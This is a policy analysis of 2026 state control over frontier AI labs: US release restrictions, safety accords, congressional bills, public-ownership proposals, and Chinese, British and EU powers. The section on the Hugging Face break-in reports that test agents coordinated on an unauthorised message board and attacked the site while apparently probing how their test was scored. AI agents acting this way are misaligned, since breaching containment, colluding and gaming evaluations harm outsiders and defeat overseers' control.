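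On 26 June OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected to stagger the launch, but not to face such tight limits. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The public announcement said only that OpenAI had shared the participants' names with the government (Fortune, 2026).

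The administration dropped the limits in early July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied giving OpenAI clearance, saying the company needed no permission. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

The official was right about the law. But the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's best model two weeks before the request, and OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused. The Cairo Review notes that executives at several labs reportedly now think officials expect early access to advanced models and regular consultation about major launches.

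The unpredictability is probably worse for developers than the delay itself, which was a modest thirteen days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, partly because large companies could capture the process, and argues that any review should at least be predictable. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, whose company published it, sits on Amazon's board. The Cairo Review adds that foreign customers may prefer open models, especially Chinese ones, if Washington can switch off American models without warning.

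The administration mostly sought joint promises from Google and the other developers. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that it had a framework for companies to review by early August. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. The title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the commitment is not legally enforceable.

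On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines under this accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Because the companies will hire the auditors themselves, an auditor who wants to keep the contract has some reason to be lenient.

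### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The testing organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

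California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on this claim.

Supporters of firmer powers cite the break-in as evidence that voluntary promises are not enough. It also shows a limit of the June order, which is about what happens before a developer gives a model to others, whereas these agents were running in OpenAI's own test. To prevent a repeat, a government would need rules about how companies use and contain their models internally.

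### The bills in Congress

By December, Congress had four main proposals to consider and had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three in the table. The fourth, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit superintelligence.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would oversee developers | What the government could stop |
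|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | A new Commerce Department regulator, using independent testers | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | A new Commerce Department regulator, using independent testers | Any advanced model that lacks approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | A new Commerce Department regulator, with its own evaluators inside the companies | Models that fail federal standards or seem too dangerous, and development that goes too fast |
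| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, independent; Greg Casar, Democrat | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Superintelligence, systems with listed "precursor" traits and, during a pause, advanced AI development |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current approach official. A licensing law would tell developers in advance whom to ask. But it might not have prevented the dispute over Fable, because government testers had attacked the safeguards before launch, officials had raised no objection, and the problem appeared two days after launch. So a good law would also need a procedure for models already in use, with a test for how bad a flaw must be to trigger it and a quick appeal.

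The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with the Hugging Face attack. It would require tests before a company used a model internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be the middle of 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

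Critics of the Sanders–Casar bill say its list of precursor traits is too broad. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

The first three bills would all leave stronger state laws in place, which is a change since the summer. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte on 23 July, would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors went further. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet, but harmful overall because it would have overridden so much state law. Obernolte has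 not formally joined the revised bill.

State laws mostly require disclosure. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report such incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws require developers to report a model that uses deception to escape their controls, which the earlier federal draft did not.

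## 2026: proposals for public ownership of AI companies

The main bills on releasing AI models would leave the leading developers privately owned. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump both proposed that the public should own part of these companies. Sanders wanted a half share of each, with voting rights and board seats, while Trump spoke of a "partnership" and gave no figure. By early December, Congress had not passed Sanders's bill, and the administration had not announced a stake in any frontier lab. But the administration already held shares in dozens of other companies, and officials were discussing buying a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia.

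### Intel and the government's other shares

In early August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over investments that Tan's previous firm had made in Chinese chip companies. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to sell the government just under 10 per cent of its shares for $8.9 billion. The price was $20.47 a share, about 17 per cent below the market price, according to *How President Trump Went From Demanding Intel's CEO Resign To Owning 10%* (2026).

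The Biden administration had already promised Intel most of this money under the CHIPS Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters (GBH (2025)). Under Biden, chip companies did not have to give up any shares. The Commerce Department could instead reclaim money from projects that missed deadlines and take part of any unexpectedly large profits, as The Daily Wire's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* explains. The Trump administration dropped both conditions from a $2.2 billion grant that Intel had already received, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). In effect, the government gave up some control over what Intel built in return for a claim on the company's value.

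The shares gave the government little control, because it got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 per cent of the company later at a fixed price. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its chip-making business falls below 51 per cent, which gives Intel a reason to keep its factories.

Intel's board apparently did not feel free to refuse the deal. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers made public through a shareholder lawsuit. In them, a Commerce Department lawyer warns Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also mention the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. Intel has kept the full meeting notes sealed, but these extracts suggest that the government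 used the unpaid grants to force the deal.

The government's Intel shares were worth $43.2 billion on 1 May 2026, almost five times what it paid. The Cato Institute's *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* argues that the higher price does not justify the purchase. A government can make money on a company without improving how it is run, especially if investors expect officials to send it customers.

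By July 2026 the government had announced 30 similar deals, worth $26.7 billion, according to CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* gives a higher count for the start of December. The companies make products including steel, chips, rocket motors and quantum computers. The Cato Institute calls the legal authority for the deals murky. In U.S. Steel the government holds a golden share, which gives it more control than its tenth of Intel does because it can veto decisions such as closing plants. In 2025 officials used the share to stop the company from winding down work at a mill in Illinois.

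The US government may take a stake in Nvidia next. Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal* reported that in August 2025 the Treasury Secretary said a stake was "not on the table" because Nvidia did not need financial support. On 1 December 2026 senior White House officials told Semafor that Trump's comments about buying one "should be taken seriously". Nvidia needs the money even less now, so the reason for buying a stake can no longer be to help a struggling company. EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reported that Trump had not yet put the idea to Nvidia or named a size or price.

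### The dispute over a guarantee

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, set off an argument about public money by suggesting a federal guarantee for data-centre loans. Lenders charge less interest if the government promises to repay a loan when the borrower cannot. On a $10 billion loan, paying 5 per cent instead of 9 per cent would save $400 million a year.

Friar soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. But in October the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer loans or guarantees to manufacturers of equipment the industry needed. The request did not include a guarantee of OpenAI's own debts.

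Guaranteeing an AI lab's debt is a worse deal for taxpayers than owning shares in it. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and the government can guarantee $50 billion of its debt, buy 5 per cent of its shares, or receive the same stake for free.

| What the government does | If the lab's value doubles | If the lab becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees $50 billion of debt | Gains nothing | Pays up to $50 billion |
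| Buys 5 per cent for $50 billion | Gains $50 billion | Loses $50 billion |
| Receives 5 per cent for free | Holds shares worth $100 billion | Loses the shares but no money it has paid |

### Sanders's fund

Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. They would have to transfer half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, and the government would not pay for the shares. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gave the bill little chance under a Republican Congress.

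The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax much more than the AI labs. It covers AI chips, data centres and advanced robotics, as well as any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* uses current share prices to estimate the fund's value. Half of Anthropic and OpenAI would provide only about a fifth of the $7 trillion, even if Anthropic were valued at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion it was seeking in November, so most of the fund would have to come from other companies, such as Nvidia.

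Companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. Google, for example, could not keep its advertising business and Google DeepMind under one owner. The bill also forbids a company with other businesses from holding an AI company. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon and Google to give up their shares in Anthropic.

A seven-member commission would run the fund, vote its shares and choose directors for each company's board. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party. The directors' goals would include workers' welfare, public safety and the environment, and the directors could put these ahead of shareholders' profits without fear of a lawsuit.

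### How much is half?

A company can pay a tax in shares by issuing new ones, but a 50 per cent tax could then mean two things. If a company with 100 shares gives the government 50 new ones, the public owns a third of the resulting 150 shares. To give the public half, the company has to issue 100 new ones.

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Treasury must hold half of all a company's shares after the company has paid the tax. A summary of the bill describes the tax as "50 percent of their equity", which could also mean half the number of shares that existed before the payment. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* also calculates that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. An investor who owned 10 per cent of the company would then own 5 per cent.

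The table shows what different numbers of free shares in a hypothetical $1 trillion company would be worth if divided among about 340 million US residents.

| New shares for every 100 existing ones | Public share of the company | Value | Value per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5 per cent | $50 billion | About $150 |
| 50 | 33 per cent | $333 billion | About $980 |
| 100 | 50 per cent | $500 billion | About $1,500 |
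| 150 | 60 per cent | $600 billion | About $1,800 |

The last row shows the bill's penalty for a company that pays too little. All these sums are based on the company keeping its value after the tax, though investors might well pay less for shares in a company whose directors had other goals.

The amounts are also the value of the shares, not what people would receive each year, which would be much less. Sanders wants to distribute 5 per cent of the fund's value annually, through direct payments and public services. If the fund held half of this $1 trillion company, that would be about $74 per person a year. His estimate of more than $1,000 a year assumes a fund worth the full $7 trillion.

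It's hard to see where the cash would come from. At Anthropic's November valuation, the fund's half would be worth $750 billion, and 5 per cent of that is $37.5 billion. If the money came from dividends, Anthropic would have to pay private shareholders the same amount, bringing the total to $75 billion. In May its revenue was running at only about $47 billion a year, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The fund could sell shares instead, but it would then own less than half of the company.

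The tax would also make it more expensive for labs to raise money, because they would have to give the fund a free share for every new one they issued. If investors put $50 billion into a lab, the fund's half would gain $25 billion, at the expense of the existing private shareholders. At that rate, Anthropic's fundraising in November would have transferred about $60 billion to the fund.

### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's offer

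Trump's idea is much vaguer. On 5 June he told reporters that the public could receive "pieces" of the AI companies and that people would then like AI better. Lichtenberg reports that Trump was considering stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Fortune (2026), citing Semafor, reported that his advisers disagreed about what to do with any shares, and that Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund while Bessent wanted to put them towards Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children.

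*Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth, and it has reportedly offered 5 per cent of its shares. Anthropic has also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. The talks with the administration were about companies giving up shares voluntarily.

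An AI company might have selfish reasons to offer the government a stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. Suppose a lab fears a law that would halve its value. Giving away 5 per cent of its shares would be worth it if this made the law at least 10 percentage points less likely.

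Since July the administration has bought stakes in more companies, but it has not announced a deal with an AI lab. Before the November midterm elections, market strategists expected Congress and the courts to scrutinize the government's shares more closely if Democrats won either house (Fortune, 2026). But Democrats may not want to sell the shares. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives were already considering how they could use such stakes after the 2028 election.

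### Turning failed labs into national laboratories

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing the labs only if they fail commercially. They argue that a lab could be useful to millions of people and still be unprofitable, because new models are expensive and soon out of date, and competitors give away similar ones a few months later.

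One proposal would split OpenAI or Anthropic in two if investors abandoned the company. Its research would move into something like the Energy Department's national laboratories, supervised by Congress. Public bodies would run its computers as a utility, much as many cities supply water. Executives and investors would get no special payout, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries.

The plan would be cheap, since a failed company's shares are worth little, though its lenders would still have claims on its property. Keeping the staff would be harder. If only one lab failed, the others could hire its best researchers, and Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave. The free competitors they point to also weaken the case for a rescue, because people could switch to another model at little cost.

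Their condition looked a long way off by November, when investors put $119.5 billion into Anthropic.

### What shares control

Shareholders elect directors, who appoint managers and approve big decisions. A 5 per cent stake would therefore give the government little say over a lab, even if the shares carried votes.

Sanders's fund would hold half the votes, so it could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders and win any vote in which one other shareholder sided with it or did not vote. It would also get shares of every class a company had issued. If it received an equivalent of the special share that gives Anthropic's founders control, the founders would be left with about a quarter of the votes. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the public equal representation on each company's board.

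He also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but his bill could make that harder. It would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave, so the commission could press each lab to be careful but apparently could not make them all slow down together. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule, because the fund's directors at every company would have the same goals.

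### When the government has to pay

When the Fifth Amendment requires compensation, courts normally award the property's market value, measured by what the owner has lost. Compensation for all of Anthropic in November would have been about $1.5 trillion, or $4,400 for each US resident.

| Government action | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Accepts shares that a company freely gives or sells | Only the agreed price, if any |
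| Restricts what a lab may release | Usually none; courts consider the loss, investors' reasonable expectations and the kind of rule |
| Runs a lab temporarily, as in the wartime takeovers | Yes, usually a fair rent |
| Takes the company or its shares permanently | Yes, the market value |
| Taxes the company's profits in cash | None |
| Taxes half its shares | Unsettled |

Sanders calls his measure an excise tax, and an ordinary tax does not require compensation. The label would also help the measure avoid the constitutional requirement that Congress divide "direct" taxes among the states by population. Companies would argue that the measure is really a tax on property, or simply a seizure.

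They could cite a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on a federal programme that had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, as much as 47 per cent in one year, to keep prices up. The Court ruled that this was a taking and that the government had to pay for it. The government could answer that the raisin programme was not a tax, and that Sanders's bill makes companies issue new shares without taking anyone's existing ones.

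Investors would still lose half their claim on the company, but they might not be able to sue. In 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan, and the government received almost 80 per cent of the company. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the Fed had exceeded its powers but awarded no money because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. If courts took the same view of Sanders's tax, each lab would have to bring its own case, preferably before government directors joined its board.

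When courts set compensation for a taking, they generally ignore price changes that the planned taking caused, so the government could not simply threaten a lab, wait for its shares to fall and then seize them cheaply. But a company that gives in to pressure and signs an agreement, as Intel did, will find it much harder to claim that the government took anything.

### Would ownership give the state too much power?

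David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Sanders's proposal on 5 June, hours before Trump spoke in favour of public stakes. He warned of a "corporate-government fusion" in which officials could use AI to watch people, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour. He also said he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax" on chief executives who had frightened the public with predictions of mass unemployment.

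His warning applies to control much more than to ownership. A fund without voting rights could pay dividends without influencing a model's answers to users. Sanders's fund would have voting rights, and its commission might not stay independent. The president could remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law on the Federal Trade Commission uses the same words, and Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners from that agency in 2025 without alleging any of these.

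Adam Thierer makes a more economic argument in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that a government that owned shares in AI companies would start choosing which companies and technologies to support. If the public needs money or protection, he prefers broad taxes and general rules.

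Sanders's supporters could reply that his tax treats all large AI companies alike, whereas Trump chooses his investments one at a time. But the bill would give small companies a strong reason to stay small, since a start-up would owe nothing at $199 million in AI revenue and half its shares at $201 million. Thierer's broad taxes would avoid that jump, though they would not give the public a vote.

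### A regulator that owns what it regulates

The federal government buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that it cannot remain neutral if it also owns part of them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). If a safety order cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a fifth, the government would lose $10 billion if it owned 5 per cent of the shares and $100 billion if it owned half.

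The government already has a milder form of this conflict because it takes 21 per cent of companies' taxable profits. But officials can watch a share price fall within minutes of an announcement, and under Sanders's plan that fall would also lower payments to households. The separate fund that Kalash proposes would help reduce the conflict, and Sanders's bill bars commissioners from owning AI shares and from working for an AI company for five years after they leave.

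The Intel deal suggests the problem is real, since the company's board papers mention government help with customers as a benefit of accepting the deal. Fortune reports that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. The White House says his children manage his assets in a trust, and nobody has accused him of insider trading. CBS News reports that Trump also owned millions of dollars in Nvidia shares while he was pressing for its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be reinstated.

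### Would it become a bailout?

Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies that lose billions of dollars "a bailout in a blazer". OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

The objection is fair if the government buys shares from a company that cannot raise money elsewhere. The government put about $50 billion into General Motors in 2009 and had lost more than $10 billion by the time it sold its last shares, though the company survived. Free shares would put no public money at risk at the start. Sanders's office goes too far in saying that the companies would bear any losses, because the fund would bear half of any fall in their value.

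His bill forbids the fund from rescuing an AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money. It would probably face more pressure to do so once every household received a payment that depended on these companies.

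## China, Britain and the European Union, 2020 to 2026

The US government can sue, buy from, restrict or invest in the leading labs because most of them are American companies. China has strong labs of its own and wide powers over them. Britain hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters, but it let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 and now has no British-owned leading lab. The European Union has one fairly large developer, Mistral, and about 450 million people American labs want to sell to.

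### China's campaign against its technology companies

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators ten days earlier. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba, an online retailer Ma also founded, $2.8 billion for making merchants sell only through its sites. That July the internet regulator made app stores remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and a year later it fined the company $1.2 billion. The government also banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which destroyed most of the private tutoring industry.

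Officials did not take over any of these companies, but by some estimates Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. Rising interest rates and pandemic lockdowns contributed to the loss. In 2022 the leadership began to promise private business more support. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with other executives, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

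The Private Economy Promotion Law took effect that May. It promises private companies equal access to markets, forbids officials to impose fines without a legal basis, and encourages capable companies to lead national research projects. It also requires private companies to accept the Communist Party's leadership. Chinese courts rarely overrule the central government, so the law is better evidence of the leadership's aims than of rights a company could enforce against the government.

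### Small shares, registration and computing

A golden share gives the Chinese state influence over a company at little cost. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors, a power an ordinary investor with 1 per cent would not get. In 2023 another state investor took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media business. The best-documented golden shares are in companies that carry news and video, where officials mainly want to control content.

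Chinese authorities have a more direct tool for AI models. Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the Chinese public. Under guidance from February 2024, developers were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

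Chinese officials therefore have a routine way to control model releases, whereas American officials improvised one in June 2026. But the Chinese tests mostly cover political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking.

The state also supplies computing and money that labs find hard to get elsewhere. The Cairo Review reports that the agency that supervises China's largest state companies has pushed them to invest in computing and support AI projects. The five-year plan that began in 2026 provides for the government to buy and lease computing services. American chip controls make this help more valuable. Local governments invest too. In March 2025, state investors from three cities put about $250 million into Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

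This support can slow a lab down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

### Limits on selling and leaving

China's decision to block Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus is the clearest sign of how far it will go. Manus makes an AI agent that runs on Western models rather than its own. It closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. As Crellin (2026) explains in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, the move got it around American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology abroad. Meta bought it in December for about $2 billion.

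Chinese authorities opened a security review in January. In March they barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale, with a one-line public explanation. The law firm O'Melveny (2026) notes that the purchase had closed months earlier and that Meta had already absorbed the business.

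Broader restrictions followed:

- **Investment.** The planning agency said in April that it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, especially from the United States (*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*).
- **Expertise.** Rules in force since June let officials review deals that send technical experts abroad or train people there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).
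- **Travel.** New exit rules in September allowed authorities to stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving the country, as Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, reports.
- **Models.** In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models and computing clusters.

InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that since the start of 2026 China had been restricting foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to go abroad. The article also mentions a report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's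 Claude.

The proposed export controls would be narrower in one respect than the American order against Fable 5, which treated any use by a foreigner as an export. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid connections. The controls would apply when a company transferred the model itself or installed it on servers abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

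The registration system could matter a great deal to other governments, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and these governments would rely on them if their relations with the American labs broke down. If Beijing stopped approving open releases, the models already available would gradually become outdated.

### Would seizing a lab cost China talent and speed?

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing steers China's AI labs instead of seizing them because a takeover would drive away researchers and slow the work. The labs rely on young engineers, commercial customers and contact with researchers abroad, and Chinese policy documents repeatedly discuss how to attract and pay such engineers.

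This can't be the whole explanation, because in 2026 Beijing restricted researchers' travel, which also frightens them. Bloomberg concluded that ambitious specialists might now have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Travel limits would make a seizure less damaging at first, because the staff could not move to California. But they could still resign, join another Chinese company or put in less effort, and the next generation might leave before becoming important enough for officials to stop them.

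A simpler explanation is that Beijing does not need to own the labs, because it can already block a release, turn away a foreign investor or stop a founder from leaving the country. The Cairo Review also makes this argument. Both explanations predict that Beijing will not seize the labs, so the fact that it has not done so does not show which is right. The campaign of 2020 to 2022 favours the simpler one, because officials punished Alibaba and Didi but left them in private hands, at a time when there was little reason to worry about AI researchers.

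Concern for talent and speed does help to explain which decisions officials leave to the labs. Officials control what models may tell the public, who may invest and who may travel, but they have mostly let the labs choose their own research and staff. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips suggests what could happen if officials interfered more. So the claim is partly right, though it explains why the labs keep some freedom better than why they remain private.

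The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if war broke out over Taiwan. An American breakthrough could have the same effect if China depended at the time on private companies with other priorities. Even then, it expects officials to tighten licences and place more of their own people in the companies before taking formal ownership.

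### Britain's testing institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the tests required very sensitive knowledge.

AISI has a budget of roughly £66 million a year and has hired researchers from the leading labs. Its arrangement with the labs is much like the American testing centre's. The labs give AISI access before release to some models that the British government could not have built itself. In return, they get free expert testing and can tell customers and politicians that an independent body has examined their product.

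It has no legal right to any of this. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with three of the leading developers, but these are not legally binding.

| Company and date | Plans for public services, science and investment | Plans for work with AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Explore using Claude to help people find government information and services | Research on what models can do and the security risks |
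| OpenAI, July 2025 | Explore uses in justice, education, defence and security; consider investing in British data centres | Share more technical information about models and their risks |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Open an automated materials laboratory in 2026; give British scientists priority access to some research tools | Research on monitoring models' reasoning and on AI's effects on people and the economy |

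In July 2025, Google's cloud business separately offered to help train up to 100,000 civil servants. None of the promises requires a lab to hand over its next model, and most are to explore, share or collaborate, so it would be hard to tell when a company had broken one.

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this weakness in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It also does not settle what happens if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The committee found ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to inspect a model or stop its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had called in July for a regulator with similar powers (MLex,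 *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026).

### Whether Britain could demand access

The British government has been reluctant to legislate on AI. Its legislative programme in May did not include a separate AI law (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*).

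His concern is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on what the law would require. A lab that already gives AISI its models would lose little if the same testing became compulsory. It might hesitate to launch in Britain if ministers could block a release without clear grounds, or if British tests differed from those elsewhere. The EU can already demand access to models, and Britain could reduce the burden on labs by accepting much of the same evidence they give the EU.

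Britain's current approach does not guarantee access either. The American export-control order of June 2026 cut off British users of Fable 5 along with everyone else.

Ministers have also sought stronger powers while resisting a general testing law. In October the government said it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI systems that escape human control, and consider how companies could report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, telling labs not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause the government proposed for the bill that month, which would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

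The clause and Reynolds's position may be compatible, because a power to inspect a particular company in an emergency is different from a duty to test every advanced model. But Britain would have trouble enforcing an order against a company with few staff or assets in the country. It could enforce one more easily against Google DeepMind, which has a large London workforce, than against a Chinese developer that releases its weights online.

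### The EU's powers over models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

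The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It has four main powers:

1. **Request information.** The Commission can demand documents and fine a company that withholds them or gives misleading answers.
2. **Evaluate a model.** The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights and source code, and for the same access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can even make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators are doing.
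3. **Request changes.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw or recall it. It can also make a company's own promises binding.
4. **Impose fines.** The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can respond before a decision, and the EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

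The percentage becomes the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million. A lab with sales of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, even if it earned very little of that in Europe. A large lab could afford this, but losing the European market would probably worry it more, especially if customers elsewhere took a ban as a sign that the product was unsafe.

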